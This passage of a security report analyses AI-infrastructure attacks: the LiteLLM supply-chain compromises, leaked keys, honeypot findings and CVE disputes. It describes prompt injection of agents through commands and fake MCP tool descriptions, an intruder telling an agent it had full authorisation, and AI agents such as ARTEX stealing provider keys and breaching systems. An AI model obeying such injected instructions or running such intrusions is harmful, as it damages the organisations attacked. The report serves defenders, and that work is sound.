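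In August 2026, the threat intelligence company CloudSEK published an estimate based on about 434,000 files that it believes the attackers captured. The Hacker News reported more than 2,100 possibly exposed organisations in its headline and more than 2,500 in its text, and warned that the totals "are not a victim count". CloudSEK got the files from confidential sources, not from the organisations named in them, and rates its confidence in each match as high or medium.

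This is better evidence than download counts, because the files came from the attackers' side. But outsiders cannot easily check where the files came from, and a file that mentions a company might belong to a contractor or an employee's private project. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) states the estimate as fact in its headline, although its text says that the figures need independent verification. It also calls the roughly 430,000 files build pipelines, which makes the attack sound much larger.

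It is also uncertain how much of the exposure came from LiteLLM. According to SOCRadar, an analysis published in August found that some of the exposure began before the malicious versions reached PyPI. Some of the files may therefore have come from machines that ran the poisoned Trivy and never installed LiteLLM. CISA added the Trivy compromise to its KEV catalog on 26 March, two days too late to warn LiteLLM's maintainers.

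### TeamPCP and the arrests

TeamPCP appeared in late 2025 and put malicious code in hundreds of open-source tools, according to *Two Alleged 'TeamPCP' Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026). The journalist Andy Greenberg, whom Krebs quotes, describes a repeating cycle in which the group poisons a tool that programmers use, steals credentials from those who install it, and uses the credentials to poison the tools those programmers make. The credential theft from Trivy's users that led to the compromise of LiteLLM fits this pattern closely. LiteLLM's users in turn include makers of other AI tools.

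The group also used a self-spreading program called Shai-Hulud, and someone published the source code of its third version in May. That month, the security company Aikido found an attack it called Mini Shai-Hulud, which had poisoned more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages, one of them the French company Mistral's official package for using its models. LiteLLM can route requests to Mistral but was unaffected because its developers had written their own connection to the service instead of using Mistral's package.

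On 26 August, Australian police charged two men, aged 21 and 23, with a combined 14 offences over their alleged membership of TeamPCP (Martin, 2026, *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*). Police allege that both were "principal participants" and received cryptocurrency for their work. The charges concern the group's wider activities.

*Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged* (Otto, 2026) reports that the whole campaign compromised more than 1,000 organisations. CloudSEK's figure for LiteLLM alone is more than twice that, but it includes organisations that may only have been exposed, so both figures can be right.

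### October: one unrevoked key

LiteLLM was still in danger after the arrests. It does not know who carried out the October attack, which its investigators traced to a mistake in May.

The leaked master key that LiteLLM never revoked was for its Agent Platform, the orchestrator it used to run its own agents. The key appeared in a public code repository on 27 May, and LiteLLM soon marked it for revocation. It still worked when an attacker used it on 10 October, 136 days after it appeared in the repository.

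The platform held a GitHub token so that its agents could propose changes to LiteLLM's code. According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), the token belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and nobody had narrowed its permissions, so the attacker could control all of the company's repositories there. That night the attacker made LiteLLM's build system run jobs that sent out the tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights, then deleted the records of those jobs within minutes.

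The attacker published nothing for eleven days. On 21 October, they overrode the protections on LiteLLM's code and pointed the release pipeline at a copy of the project whose owner's name differed from BerriAI's by one hyphen.

| Time on 21 October (UTC) | Event | Minutes after publication |
|---|---|---|
| 10:08 to 11:08 | The attacker changes the protections and the pipeline | Before |
| 11:39 | Version 1.107.0 appears on PyPI | 0 |
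| 11:46 | Malicious container images appear on two registries | 7 |
| 11:53 | The attacker starts deleting records of the release | 14 |
| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf of the security company Upwind reports the attack | 27 |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the package | 104 |
| 14:20 | The affected Docker Hub labels no longer lead to malicious images | 161 |

An outsider identified the attack in less than half an hour, but the package stayed available for another 77 minutes and the container images for longer. The delay mattered because the malware ran on each infected machine as soon as Python started.

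This time the official images were also malicious, because the pipeline built them from the same source. The labels "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable" all pointed to them for a time. These labels move from version to version, like the "champion" alias in Pellworth's model registry, so an operator who pulled "main-stable" that afternoon could have received the malicious version without deciding to upgrade.

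Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, summarises the security company SafeDep's analysis of the malware. Like the March code, the malware stole cloud credentials and SSH keys. It also took passwords saved in browsers, tokens for AI development tools and the provider keys in the gateway's own database, and it installed a backdoor. Endor Labs' *LiteLLM 1.107.0 Compromised* confirms that the code ran even if nobody started LiteLLM.

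Installing a clean version over the malicious one was not enough. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a summary for the Korean PyTorch community, tells affected operators to delete the malicious files first, then install version 1.106.2 and replace every secret the machine could reach.

Early reports gave a different explanation of how the attacker got in. On 21 October, LiteLLM thought the GitHub tokens had come from the logs of one of its gateways, which it had left exposed to the internet. In their account two days later, Wang and LiteLLM's security director, Oliver Jensen, traced the attack to the Agent Platform's key and said that some of the company's earlier statements had been wrong.

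### From LiteLLM's orchestrator to other companies' gateways

The October attack passed through every kind of server that Pellworth runs. The attacker used a secret from an orchestrator to get into the store that held a gateway's source code. The release pipeline then built the attacker's code into the gateway, and public package and image registries distributed it. The compromised gateway leaked the provider keys of any organisation that installed it.

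LiteLLM's Agent Platform was presumably reachable from outside, since a stranger could log in with the leaked key. Organisations that installed version 1.107.0 could be compromised even if they had no exposed servers themselves. Their safety depended on LiteLLM's server, which few of them would have known about.

Suppose Pellworth's gateway was on a private network on 21 October and its build server installed the newest LiteLLM at noon. The malware would have been running on the gateway's machine, so it could have requested cloud credentials from the metadata service without needing a flaw such as SSRF. It could also have read the provider keys from the database.

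If Pellworth's artifact repository had cached version 1.107.0 at noon, it could have kept supplying that copy after PyPI quarantined the original. The published times show when the public sources were dangerous, but the danger at Pellworth would have lasted until someone removed the cached copy.

Pellworth's support agent is in a similar position to LiteLLM's Agent Platform. Its orchestrator holds credentials for the mailbox and the gateway, and a developer might later give it a GitHub token so it can correct help pages. That task needs access to only one repository, but a token from an administrator's account would also work, so nobody would have an immediate reason to replace it with a narrower one.

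### What a valid signature proves

A digital signature is a code that a maker calculates from a file using a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed that exact file. If someone changes the file afterwards, the check fails.

LiteLLM had no such signatures on its releases in March. Dholakia and Jaff planned to add them so that users could confirm that a release came from LiteLLM. They wrote that releases would then be safe even if someone published malicious ones with stolen credentials. That was reasonable for an attack like the one in March, because the attackers had PyPI credentials and had bypassed the pipeline, so they could have uploaded a file but could not have signed it without also getting the signing key. The signatures would still have protected only operators who checked them before installing.

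In October, the attacker controlled the pipeline itself. LiteLLM acknowledges that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version, so the signature was valid. An operator who checked it could have installed the malware with more confidence than one who hadn't. The signature correctly showed where the release came from but not whether the code was safe, because a pipeline signs whatever its controllers have it build.

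LiteLLM replaced its signing key on 23 October, and since 15 November it has signed releases without a stored key, so there is no permanent key to steal. Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* reproduces the new check, which confirms that a particular release workflow in BerriAI's GitHub organisation signed the image. However, someone who could change that workflow, as the October attacker changed the old one, could probably still get a valid signature for malicious code.

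A different check, comparing each release with the public source code it was supposedly built from, would probably have exposed both attacks. LiteLLM ran this check on its earlier releases after the March incident. The March versions contained code that was absent from that source. The October version came from a copy of the project under another owner's name, so it should also have failed a comparison with the real project's source.

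Comparing a release with its source takes more work than checking a signature, and it can fail too. The October attacker had enough access to put malicious code into LiteLLM's real repository. If they had, the release would have matched the source, and someone would have had to read the code and recognise what it did. The attacker may have chosen not to do this because the developers are more likely to notice changes to the real repository.

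### What two approvals prove

LiteLLM's approval rule was meant to prevent one compromised account from publishing a release. Normally, an authorised engineer started the release, and a special account approved it. That account worked only from a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier in the week of the attack, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule to publish fixes more often, so any engineer could approve a release that another engineer had started.

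*LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) explains that the attacker used tokens stolen from two engineers to submit the release and approve it. GitHub recorded approval by two accounts, but one intruder was using both. A two-person rule works only if the system can verify that two people are present, and a token can't establish that because anyone who has it can use it.

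The two approvals were also less independent than they looked, because the attacker used the owner's token to get both engineers' tokens. The attacker used the same organisation-wide access to override the protections on the code. LiteLLM's first report, on 21 October, had said that the attacker had to defeat "multiple independent security controls". Once LiteLLM had left the owner's token on an orchestrator with a leaked master key, requiring a third engineer's approval might only have meant that the attacker had to steal one more token.

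The older rule would have been a more serious obstacle, because the attacker could not copy a device in an office over the internet. The evidence doesn't show that it would have stopped the attack, however. An organisation owner can often change approval settings, and the attacker had already overridden other protections, so the outcome depends on whether an owner could switch off the device rule without the device. If so, the attacker would still have had to make another visible change, which would have given LiteLLM another chance to notice.

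### What LiteLLM changed afterwards

LiteLLM had improved its pipeline after March. It separated the pipeline's steps, pinned the versions of its tools, and replaced permanent publishing passwords with temporary credentials issued to the pipeline. These changes were aimed at attackers who steal a password from a build and publish from elsewhere. They also made the pipeline the only place that could produce a trusted release, so control of it became more valuable to an attacker.

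The company published planned changes on 30 October and announced a new release schedule and a trial of a long-term support version on 2 November, according to LiteLLM's list of posts. Long-term support versions get fixes for an extended period without frequent new features. A slower schedule could improve security, because LiteLLM had relaxed its approval rule to release more often.

The company also opened a private registry on 12 November to address a different risk. LiteLLM (2026) argues that attackers can use AI agents to quickly turn a published fix into instructions for exploiting the flaw it repairs. The company will therefore distribute fixes for the most severe flaws privately at first, then publish them once organisations have had time to update. The first fixes distributed this way may come from a review that the security company Trail of Bits finished in November.

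Customers on LiteLLM's existing private enterprise version escaped the October attack, which is a point in favour of separate distribution channels. But an outside researcher reported the malicious public version, 27 minutes after it appeared, and fewer outsiders can examine a private release. If a private release were poisoned, its users would depend more heavily on LiteLLM and their own scans to notice.

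## What intruders do and how fast they arrive

The poisoned LiteLLM release of October 2026 provides one of the few public timelines of what attackers do with secrets stolen from real companies. Martin, citing Wiz's count, reports about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of uploading the package, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon Web Services (AWS) logins to see which of Amazon's AI models each account could use.

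Companies seldom publish such details, so most of the evidence about intruders' behaviour comes from decoys.

### Break-ins on real servers

Darktrace's *When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface* describes a cloud server named LiteLLM-Proxy that was mining cryptocurrency on 12 June 2026. The server appeared to be a gateway to Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for running AI models. The attacker earns money from the mining while the victim pays for the computing power. Criminals have long done this to cloud servers of every kind.

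An attacker who wants only processor time may ignore the provider keys but could still steal them, so if Pellworth found a cryptocurrency miner on its gateway, it should replace all three keys.

In *When AI infrastructure becomes the target*, Microsoft researchers Gund and Maniath (2026) describe attacks on exposed AI systems in which intruders exploited LiteLLM gateways. Besides mining cryptocurrency, the intruders collected credentials and set up persistence, a way to get back in later, such as a hidden program that restarts with the server. Installing the missing update after a break-in closes the original hole but may leave this second way in.

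Wiz also reports that outside researchers have linked the ransomware group Qilin to attacks combining the flaw in LiteLLM's MCP test functions with the one in Starlette. Ransomware groups lock or steal a company's files and demand payment. Wiz names no victims, so its report is better evidence that Qilin is interested in gateways than that the attacks caused losses.

### What intruders did on decoys

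The intruders on Wiz's honeypots often knew the software well. On LiteLLM, some took the master key from the running program's memory, so keeping the key off the disk would not have protected it. Others used the MCP test functions to start a miner, made the connection test appear to succeed, and deleted the installation files while the miner kept running. On a Langflow honeypot, an intruder hid a miner in a folder with the same name as Claude Code's settings folder, which an administrator could easily mistake for a developer's own.

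Wiz also saw attackers test whether agents would follow their instructions by telling them to run a command that contacts a server the attackers controlled. A connection to that server showed that the agent could run commands, even though the attackers never saw its reply. Wiz calls this blind prompt injection. In the successful sessions, the attackers ended by installing a cryptominer.

In October 2026, the security company Sekoia described a decoy Flowise server it had set up. One intruder stole the decoy's credentials and then tried to use its AI agent to help plan attacks, giving it information gathered about real targets. An intruder who did this at Pellworth would be using the company's model account as well as its data.

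Attackers' interest in MCP servers seems to be recent. An earlier experiment, GreyNoise's *Deploying MCP Honeypots*, found no targeted attacks on them. OffSeq's *AI-Native security platform* summarises a later experiment, in which other researchers ran a decoy from May to July 2026. About 1,000 sources reached the decoy, 596 communicated using MCP, and 24 exploited it. Those 24 ran 628 commands and searched the decoy's store of secrets 248 times. Tool calls rose from 39 in May to 877 by mid-July, but with so few intruders, one or two busy ones could explain much of the increase.

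An intruder may also use an MCP server to attack the agents that connect to it. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in August someone wrote fake tool descriptions containing instructions into one of Amazon's decoys. Any agent that later read those descriptions might have followed the instructions.

### LLMjacking

LLMjacking means using stolen access to run models at the victim's expense. That access may be a provider key, a gateway's master key or a login to a cloud account that is allowed to run models.

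*Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, September 2026) reports how soon thieves try such credentials. Decoy servers offered fake AWS credentials, each of which raised an alert when someone used it. On 29 August, a machine in Tokyo collected 17 sets and within ten seconds was using them to send requests to the cheapest text model on Bedrock. AWS refused all 19 requests because the researchers had given the credentials no permissions. On 3 September, a machine in Brussels also took ten seconds to start using the credentials it collected.

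The thief used six machines over six days and disguised them as the web crawlers of well-known AI companies. The program searched for cloud passwords and the settings files of AI coding tools. hrbrmstr suggests the thief may have been checking credentials before selling them, trying to use models for free, or finding out what else each account could access. Every request failed, so the study can't show which.

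The ten-second figure for the October attack covers the time from the theft of a credential to its first use. The four-and-a-half-hour figure starts at the upload of the malicious package, so it includes the time victims took to install it.

Attackers can also run models without stealing a key if a server has no login. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports nearly 10,000 attack attempts on a network of decoys and says attackers ran their own AI agents through exposed model servers. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes someone who used a decoy this way to direct an agent at a French auction site, and told the agent it had full authorisation. Zenity Labs blocked the attempt.

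If this happened through Pellworth's gateway, the bill might be the smaller problem. The model company's records would show requests from Pellworth's account for help attacking a website, and the company might suspend the account, which would cut off the applications that depend on it.

### Attacks run by AI agents

ARTEX is an open-source tool that uses AI agents to carry out penetration tests, the simulated attacks that organisations commission to find their own weaknesses. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) says the developer released it in July 2026 and criminals had adopted it by August. The developer withdrew it in October, but copies still circulate.

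Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, reports that the company's decoy network, MadPot, received requests from ARTEX agents from 3 October to 5 November. Some decoys posed as model servers, and attackers used them to run their agents, so the agents sent Amazon their instructions, notes and results. Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026) says these records described work against "hundreds of targets".

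One campaign used AI agents to look for provider keys in exposed copies of LiteLLM, Dify (an orchestrator for building AI applications), Langflow and similar products. The agents collected keys, tested them and put the working ones in a shared pool. The campaign ran the agents' own models on the stolen keys, so each theft helped fund the next. The agents also graded their finds, with leads lowest, working keys in the middle, and anything with a measurable payoff, such as readable data or a balance to spend, highest.

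The intruders got in by ordinary methods. Amazon's list includes unfinished installations that anyone could claim, management pages without a login, LiteLLM's example master key, and known flaws in Langflow and RAGFlow, another tool for building AI applications.

Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* points out that this evidence comes from decoys, not victims. The agents' notes are more informative than a record of scans because they describe work against other organisations. But a target in those notes may have kept the agent out, so "hundreds of targets" does not mean hundreds of break-ins.

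The ARTEX cases the FBI singles out involve financial institutions and a backup service rather than gateways. Attackers took personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. A compromise of ConnectWise's cloud backup service gave attackers access to more than 2,250 customers' systems. In some intrusions, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

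Amazon also recorded what may have been an autonomous agent attacking a decoy MCP server, whose fake tools seemed to supply cloud credentials. The intruder picked the credential tool 348 milliseconds after reading the tool descriptions, and within ten seconds it had tested the credentials and opened another connection. It took 94 actions in 12.7 minutes. It scheduled tasks that would let it return, listed storage and user accounts, asked for a Bedrock key, and tried five ways to copy out the test data.

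Amazon has only "moderate confidence" that this was an AI agent, according to Faisal. A carefully written script could have been as fast, but it could not normally use tools it wasn't written for. For Pellworth, the speed matters more than the cause, because an intruder this fast would already have finished if an administrator took fifteen minutes to read an alert.

An intrusion can include quick bursts and still last for days. Elastic's *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* describes an AI-run attack that made 56 requests to AWS in 141 milliseconds. The attack lasted 16 days and used eight identities in four accounts, so a defender who missed the burst still had time to stop the rest.

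Evidence of successful attacks of this kind grew during the autumn. McCarthy and Ramati (2026), in *Agentic Attacks*, link nine incidents at AI developer platforms to the trend and report "explosive growth" in successful attacks in the three weeks before 23 November. They also call these attacks noisy, which should make them easier to spot. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) lists warning signs, including failed requests that the attacker immediately changes and retries, and credentials used as soon as they are found.

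### How soon attacks reach a new server

Amazon's decoys recorded about 689,000 attempts to exploit flaws in AI software in the first quarter of 2026 and 6.2 million in the third, a ninefold rise, according to 林 (2026), in *AWS誘捕系統實測 AI Agent不到13分鐘狂飆94項入侵指令*. Attempts against other software rose by 80% in the same period, so a general increase in scanning explains only a small part of the rise.

More than 70% of the AI-related exploits Amazon saw in 2026 had not appeared in its data before. Part of the rise probably came from the many flaws researchers published during the year, which gave attackers more to try. The figures also count attempts, and one automated tool can make thousands without breaking into a system.

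The median time for an attack on AI software to reach a new Amazon decoy fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026. The fastest took 87 seconds. Suppose a Pellworth developer puts a new orchestrator on a public address at 9:00 a.m. and plans to add a password after lunch. At the 2026 median time, the first such attack would arrive at 10:47 a.m.

The 107 minutes covers only exploits written for AI products, and other attacks would probably come sooner. Across all kinds of software, attackers find cloud systems with possible security problems within 90 seconds and start trying to exploit them within three minutes, according to AWS's *Real-time malware defense*. None of these figures measures when an attack succeeds, and a server with a secure login and up-to-date software might withstand every attack.

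### How soon attacks follow a disclosure

A company with an established server is concerned instead with how long it has to install an update once a flaw becomes public. The answer depends heavily on which event that time is measured from.

SC Media reports an attack on CVE-2026-42208, the SQL injection flaw in LiteLLM, within 36 hours of disclosure. That period is counted from when the flaw entered GitHub's advisory database. BerriAI had published its own advisory more than five days before the first attack, so an operator who followed LiteLLM's announcements had over three days more warning than one who waited for GitHub's database.

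| Flaw | When the clock starts | First recorded attack |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-42208 | Maker's advisory | More than 5 days later |
| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-42208 | Entry in GitHub's database | About 36 hours later |
| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-59822 | Release of the fix | About 10 weeks later |
| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-59822 | Publication of the CVE | 1 day earlier |
| Langflow, CVE-2026-33017 | Advisory | About 20 hours later |
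| MLflow, CVE-2026-64849 | Assignment of the CVE | Within hours |

The MCP login bypass, CVE-2026-59822, has the widest gap between the possible starting dates for measuring how fast attackers arrived. Wiz says attackers often study fixes in open-source code and build attacks before anyone assigns a CVE, so releasing a fix can alert them.

Attackers could already move within hours of a flaw's disclosure in 2025, as Amazon saw that December when they tried to exploit React2Shell, a flaw in widely used web software. Michael Clark of the security company Sysdig told SC Media that attackers took an average of 23 days to exploit a flaw in 2025 and now take hours, but this compares an average with some of the fastest cases.

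Hanah-Marie Darley of the AI company Geordie AI disagreed with Clark in the same article. She said the speed was not new, but the attackers had become more precise. They showed they understood LiteLLM's structure and went straight for the keys instead of scanning broadly.

### Whether patching can keep up

Clark concludes that "patching vulnerabilities alone won't help you keep up". The argument relies on three claims:

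- Attackers start using a flaw within hours or days of its publication.
- Operators usually need longer than that to install the update.
- An attacker is likely to find a vulnerable server in the meantime and get in.

Suppose Pellworth updates its gateway every Monday morning, and a flaw becomes public at a random moment in the week, with a fix available at once. Pellworth waits between 0 and 168 hours to install the fix, or 84 hours on average. If attacks begin after 36 hours, the chance that the gateway is still vulnerable when they start is (168 − 36) / 168, or about 79%. The same calculation gives the other figures below.

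| Attacks begin after | Still vulnerable with weekly updates | Still vulnerable with daily updates |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 98% | 83% |
| 20 hours | 88% | 17% |
| 36 hours | 79% | 0% |
| 5 days | 29% | 0% |

Weekly updates usually come too late in all but the slowest case. Daily updates come in time if attackers take 36 hours, and mostly do if they take 20. But most companies on either schedule would still be unpatched when attackers exploited a flaw like MLflow's, which they used within hours.

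The result is better for an operator who installs every release without waiting for a CVE. With weekly updates, Pellworth would have fixed the MCP login bypass about nine weeks before the first recorded attack. But updating more often raises the risk of installing a malicious release. The malicious LiteLLM release in October was on PyPI for 104 minutes. A company that installed the newest version once a week, at a random time, would have had about a 1% chance of installing it, while a company that updated every hour would certainly have done so.

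The claim that an attacker will probably get in is the hardest to support. The 79% is the chance that Pellworth's gateway is still vulnerable when someone records the first attack anywhere, often on a decoy, rather than the chance of a break-in at Pellworth.

Much of the traffic that reaches a decoy is indiscriminate scanning with no follow-up attack. Enterprise Security Tech describes two addresses that opened more than 80,000 sessions in eleven days and sent trivial questions, apparently only to find out which models would answer. In the MCP study that OffSeq summarises, about 2% of the sources exploited the decoy. Scans are still a risk because an attacker who already has a list of LiteLLM gateways can start attacking them as soon as the next flaw appears.

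Many attempts also fail. Amazon found that an attacker who used AI to break into firewalls moved on from better-protected targets and, once inside a network, "largely failed" at anything beyond the simplest automated attacks (Carrier Management, 2026). The attacker still got into more than 600 devices. The report is from February, and the ARTEX cases suggest that later tools can do more.

If Pellworth's gateway accepts connections only from the company's own network, an attacker must get into that network before using the flaw, and in most weeks the Monday update would come first. For a gateway that must stay on a public address, the timings support Clark's claim that updates alone are not enough.

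Updates still matter, because attackers keep using old flaws for as long as they find vulnerable servers. CISA had added CVE-2025-3248, the Langflow flaw on Amazon's list of ARTEX methods, to its KEV catalog 17 months before the decoys recorded the campaign.

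## Software flaw or setup error: where the maker's responsibility ends

Pellworth can install an update only if the maker has written one. Makers have written none for some of the weaknesses that attackers use, because they consider those weaknesses useful features or operator mistakes. Researchers who dispute this usually agree with the maker about how the software behaves but disagree about who should have prevented the harm.

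### Four kinds of weakness

A defect is behaviour the maker didn't intend. CVE-2026-42208, for example, let a caller's text become part of a database command in BerriAI's software.

An unsafe default is a setting that ships with software and leaves the software open to attack until someone changes the setting. Before version 1.82.0, a LiteLLM gateway without a master key was coded to give every caller administrator rights. The standard catalogue of software weaknesses has an entry for unsafe defaults, and CIRCL's *CWE-1188* lists 404 published flaws under it.

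Some features let an attacker do serious harm even when they work as designed, but the maker included them on purpose and some customers need them. Langflow's ability to run users' Python code is an example.

A security problem is the operator's mistake when the operator has changed a safe default or ignored a clear instruction. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from its own machine and Artifactory disables anonymous access, so an operator has to change a setting to allow wider access.

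| Kind of weakness | Does it get a CVE? | What the maker usually does |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | Usually | Releases a fix |
| Unsafe default | Sometimes | Documents it, or changes it in a later version |
| Dangerous feature | Rarely | Documents the risk |
| Operator's mistake | Rarely | Refers the operator to the instructions |

The example master key in LiteLLM's setup guide is hard to classify as either a software flaw or a setup error. An operator who keeps it has made a mistake by ignoring an instruction to replace it. But LiteLLM chose to print a working key, and anyone who copies the guide's settings without reading the comments ends up with it, so in practice it is much like an unsafe default.

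### What depends on the label

Many security scanners compare installed software versions with a database of published flaws. Suppose Pellworth runs an old version of LiteLLM with the example key. The scanner reports the known flaws in that version, Pellworth updates, and the alerts disappear. The example key still works, but the scanner does not report it because it has no CVE. CISA's KEV catalog also lists only flaws with a CVE, so no federal repair deadline applies to the key.

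The organisations that assign CVEs follow the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), whose current version took effect on 25 August. Under these rules, they should generally treat an insecure default as a vulnerability, especially if it is surprising or an attacker can exploit it directly. They may make an exception for a default that is widely known and consistently well documented. They should not issue a CVE for a well-documented setting that an operator chose to change. If they can't decide after a good-faith effort, they should issue a CVE.

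These rules followed a debate in which CVE Program participants worried that "insecure" was too subjective. Some feared that makers would choose worse designs to avoid a CVE. The participants repeatedly mentioned an "element of surprise", which explains why documentation matters so much.

Many makers assign CVEs for their own products, so they often decide first whether a flaw gets one. If a flaw is already public and the maker declines or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a body higher up in the CVE programme decides. MITRE, the non-profit that acts as the programme's secretariat, can also assign a CVE after a valid dispute over a maker's refusal.

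An earlier version of the CVE Program's *CVE Record Dispute Policy* lists a product's security policy among the evidence that a party to a dispute can submit. A maker can therefore influence the outcome of a dispute in advance by stating in that policy what it will not treat as a flaw.

### LiteLLM's policy on setup mistakes

According to The Hacker News, LiteLLM's written policy is that attacks that depend on a setup mistake are "explicitly not in scope", with an unset master key as the example. The policy still contained that example in September 2026, although version 1.82.0 had already stopped treating callers as administrators when no key was set.

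The policy also affects what researchers look for. A published copy of LiteLLM's rules offers $500 to $1,500 for a way to use the gateway without logging in, and up to $3,000 for a supply-chain compromise. It offers nothing for flaws that let a logged-in user gain more rights, the kind Obsidian Security found.

A reasonable argument for the exclusion is that without it, LiteLLM could receive a report for every badly configured gateway on the internet, and its developers could fix none of those gateways by changing the code. But the argument is much weaker for an unset key than for a deliberate change to a safe setting, because LiteLLM could fix the unset key for new installations, and did.

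### Two scores for one flaw

CVE-2026-59821, a flaw in LiteLLM's guardrail feature, let an administrator's code take over the gateway process. Before version 1.82.0, LiteLLM checked guardrail code when a user tested it but not when they saved it for real use. Wiz and LiteLLM's maintainers both accept that this was a defect. Wiz describes it as code execution with full control inside the gateway's container, while the maintainers rate its severity Low.

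Red Hat, which distributes open-source software, explains in *CVE-2026-59821* why it disagrees with the maintainers' score. NVD gives the same score as Red Hat. OSV's *CVE-2026-59821* (2026) lists the components of the maintainers' score.

| | LiteLLM's maintainers | Red Hat and NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Score out of 10 | 2.1 | 7.2 |
| Version of the scoring system | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| Rights the attacker needs | High | High |
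| Harm to secrecy, integrity and availability | Low | High |

The two versions of the scoring system use different formulas, so the 5.1-point gap is not a precise measure of the disagreement. Everyone agrees that the attacker needs administrator rights, but the component ratings differ on the harm. Red Hat rates it high because the attacker gains full control of the gateway process and any secrets it can read.

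The maintainers' low rating makes some sense if it measures only what an administrator gains from the flaw. Administrators can already read the provider keys, and they can start programs on the server by adding certain MCP servers.

That reasoning fails for an older gateway with no master key, because GitLab notes that an unauthenticated attacker could exploit the flaw there. If Red Hat's assessment changed only to say that the attacker needs no privileges, the score would be 9.8. The maintainers can exclude this case only if they treat the missing key as the operator's responsibility.

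A similar disagreement arose over CVE-2026-40217, which let code escape the restrictions on guardrail tests. X41 D-Sec (2026), a security company that found the flaw, scored it 8.7, assuming that an ordinary account was enough to exploit it. GitLab's *CVE-2026-40217* (2026) says that default configurations require an administrator's credential. According to The Hacker News, Obsidian scored its full attack chain 9.9; that chain first turned an ordinary user into an administrator.

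### What administrators can do by design

The forwarding route that lets LiteLLM administrators reach internal addresses has no CVE, and even Wiz calls it arguably "working as intended".

MLflow's webhook flaw gave users a very similar ability, but it did get a CVE. The flaw bypassed a check meant to block internal addresses, whereas LiteLLM has no such check and limits its feature to administrators.

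This distinction makes sense in a catalogue of flaws but is of little use to an operator. A thief who gets Pellworth's cloud credentials through the LiteLLM feature can do as much damage as one who gets them through the MLflow flaw. An update fixes the MLflow flaw, but Pellworth itself has to restrict the LiteLLM feature. The Hacker News reports that switching to Amazon's stricter version of the metadata service doesn't stop the attack.

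### Ray's missing login

Wiz's *CVE-2023-48022* reports that the lack of a login on Ray's job interface was discovered in August 2023 and that attacks began in September. The flaw has a severity score of 9.8, but NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* still marks the record as disputed, because Anyscale maintains that Ray is meant only for controlled networks.

Anyscale added an optional login to Ray in November 2025. The login uses a token, a secret that all the machines in a Ray cluster share. Writing for the company in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, Saglam (2025) said that relying on network controls was enough for trusted environments but "not ideal for shared or cloud-hosted deployments".

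Six days later, VulnCheck published a new CVE, scored 9.3, because the login was off by default. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* classes this as an insecure default. VulnCheck withdrew the CVE on 2 December at MITRE's request because, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), it did not describe a valid vulnerability under "the vendor's product security model". A week later, the record also listed a conflict with the 2023 CVE as a reason.

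The withdrawal did not reach every database. OSV's *GHSA-gx77-xgc2-4888* (2025), a copy of GitHub's advisory, still listed a score of 9.3 after an update in February 2026. Two companies with the same version of Ray could therefore get different scan results if their scanners use different databases.

Ray would still be a difficult case under the CVE rules of August 2026. Attackers could directly exploit its open job interface, which favours assigning a CVE, but Anyscale had documented the open interface for years, which allows an exception.

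Anyscale changed the default anyway. According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 turns on the login by default for clusters on a single machine, with some exceptions. According to the development documentation, versions from 2.61 on do this for every cluster unless the operator turns the login off. The CVE dispute therefore matters mainly to operators of older versions, who still have to turn on the login themselves.

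### The makers' argument

Makers who reject responsibility for break-ins of this kind generally rely on three claims:

- The documentation explains what the software is for and how to run it safely.
- Administrators are trusted, so using their powers is not an attack.
- Operators control their own networks, and the maker does not.

If all three are true, an operator who puts the software on a public address or gives away an administrator's credential has caused the problem.

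The documentation claim is strong in Ray's case because operators who have read Ray's *Security* should know the risk. It warns that anyone who can reach certain ports can run any code on the cluster, and it makes the providers of the computing platform responsible for a safe network.

However, some companies get AI software only as part of another product and may never see its documentation. Makers can reply that whoever bundles the software should read the documentation and choose safe settings. Red Hat did this for Ray by building the recommended network restrictions into OpenShift AI 3.0, where they protect clusters by default. But this helps only customers whose vendors take the same care.

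Makers can also reasonably trust administrators, because most software has an account that can change everything. Removing dangerous functions would make the product less useful and wouldn't stop a dishonest administrator for long. But the software can't verify who is using an administrator's credential. Obsidian's chain gave administrator powers to ordinary users, and an older gateway gave them to everyone if its key was unset.

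An operator may also trust its administrators with less than the maker assumes. Pellworth might make a developer a LiteLLM administrator so that she can set budgets, without meaning to give her the machine's cloud permissions. The maker's best reply is that it can't know what those permissions are, and that Pellworth should not have given the machine more than it needs. That criticism is fair, but LiteLLM could still block internal addresses by default and let administrators add exceptions.

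The network claim is partly true, since Anyscale can't configure a customer's firewall. But it depends on everything inside the network being safe. CVE-2025-62593 let a malicious web page reach Ray on a developer's computer even if Ray had no public address.

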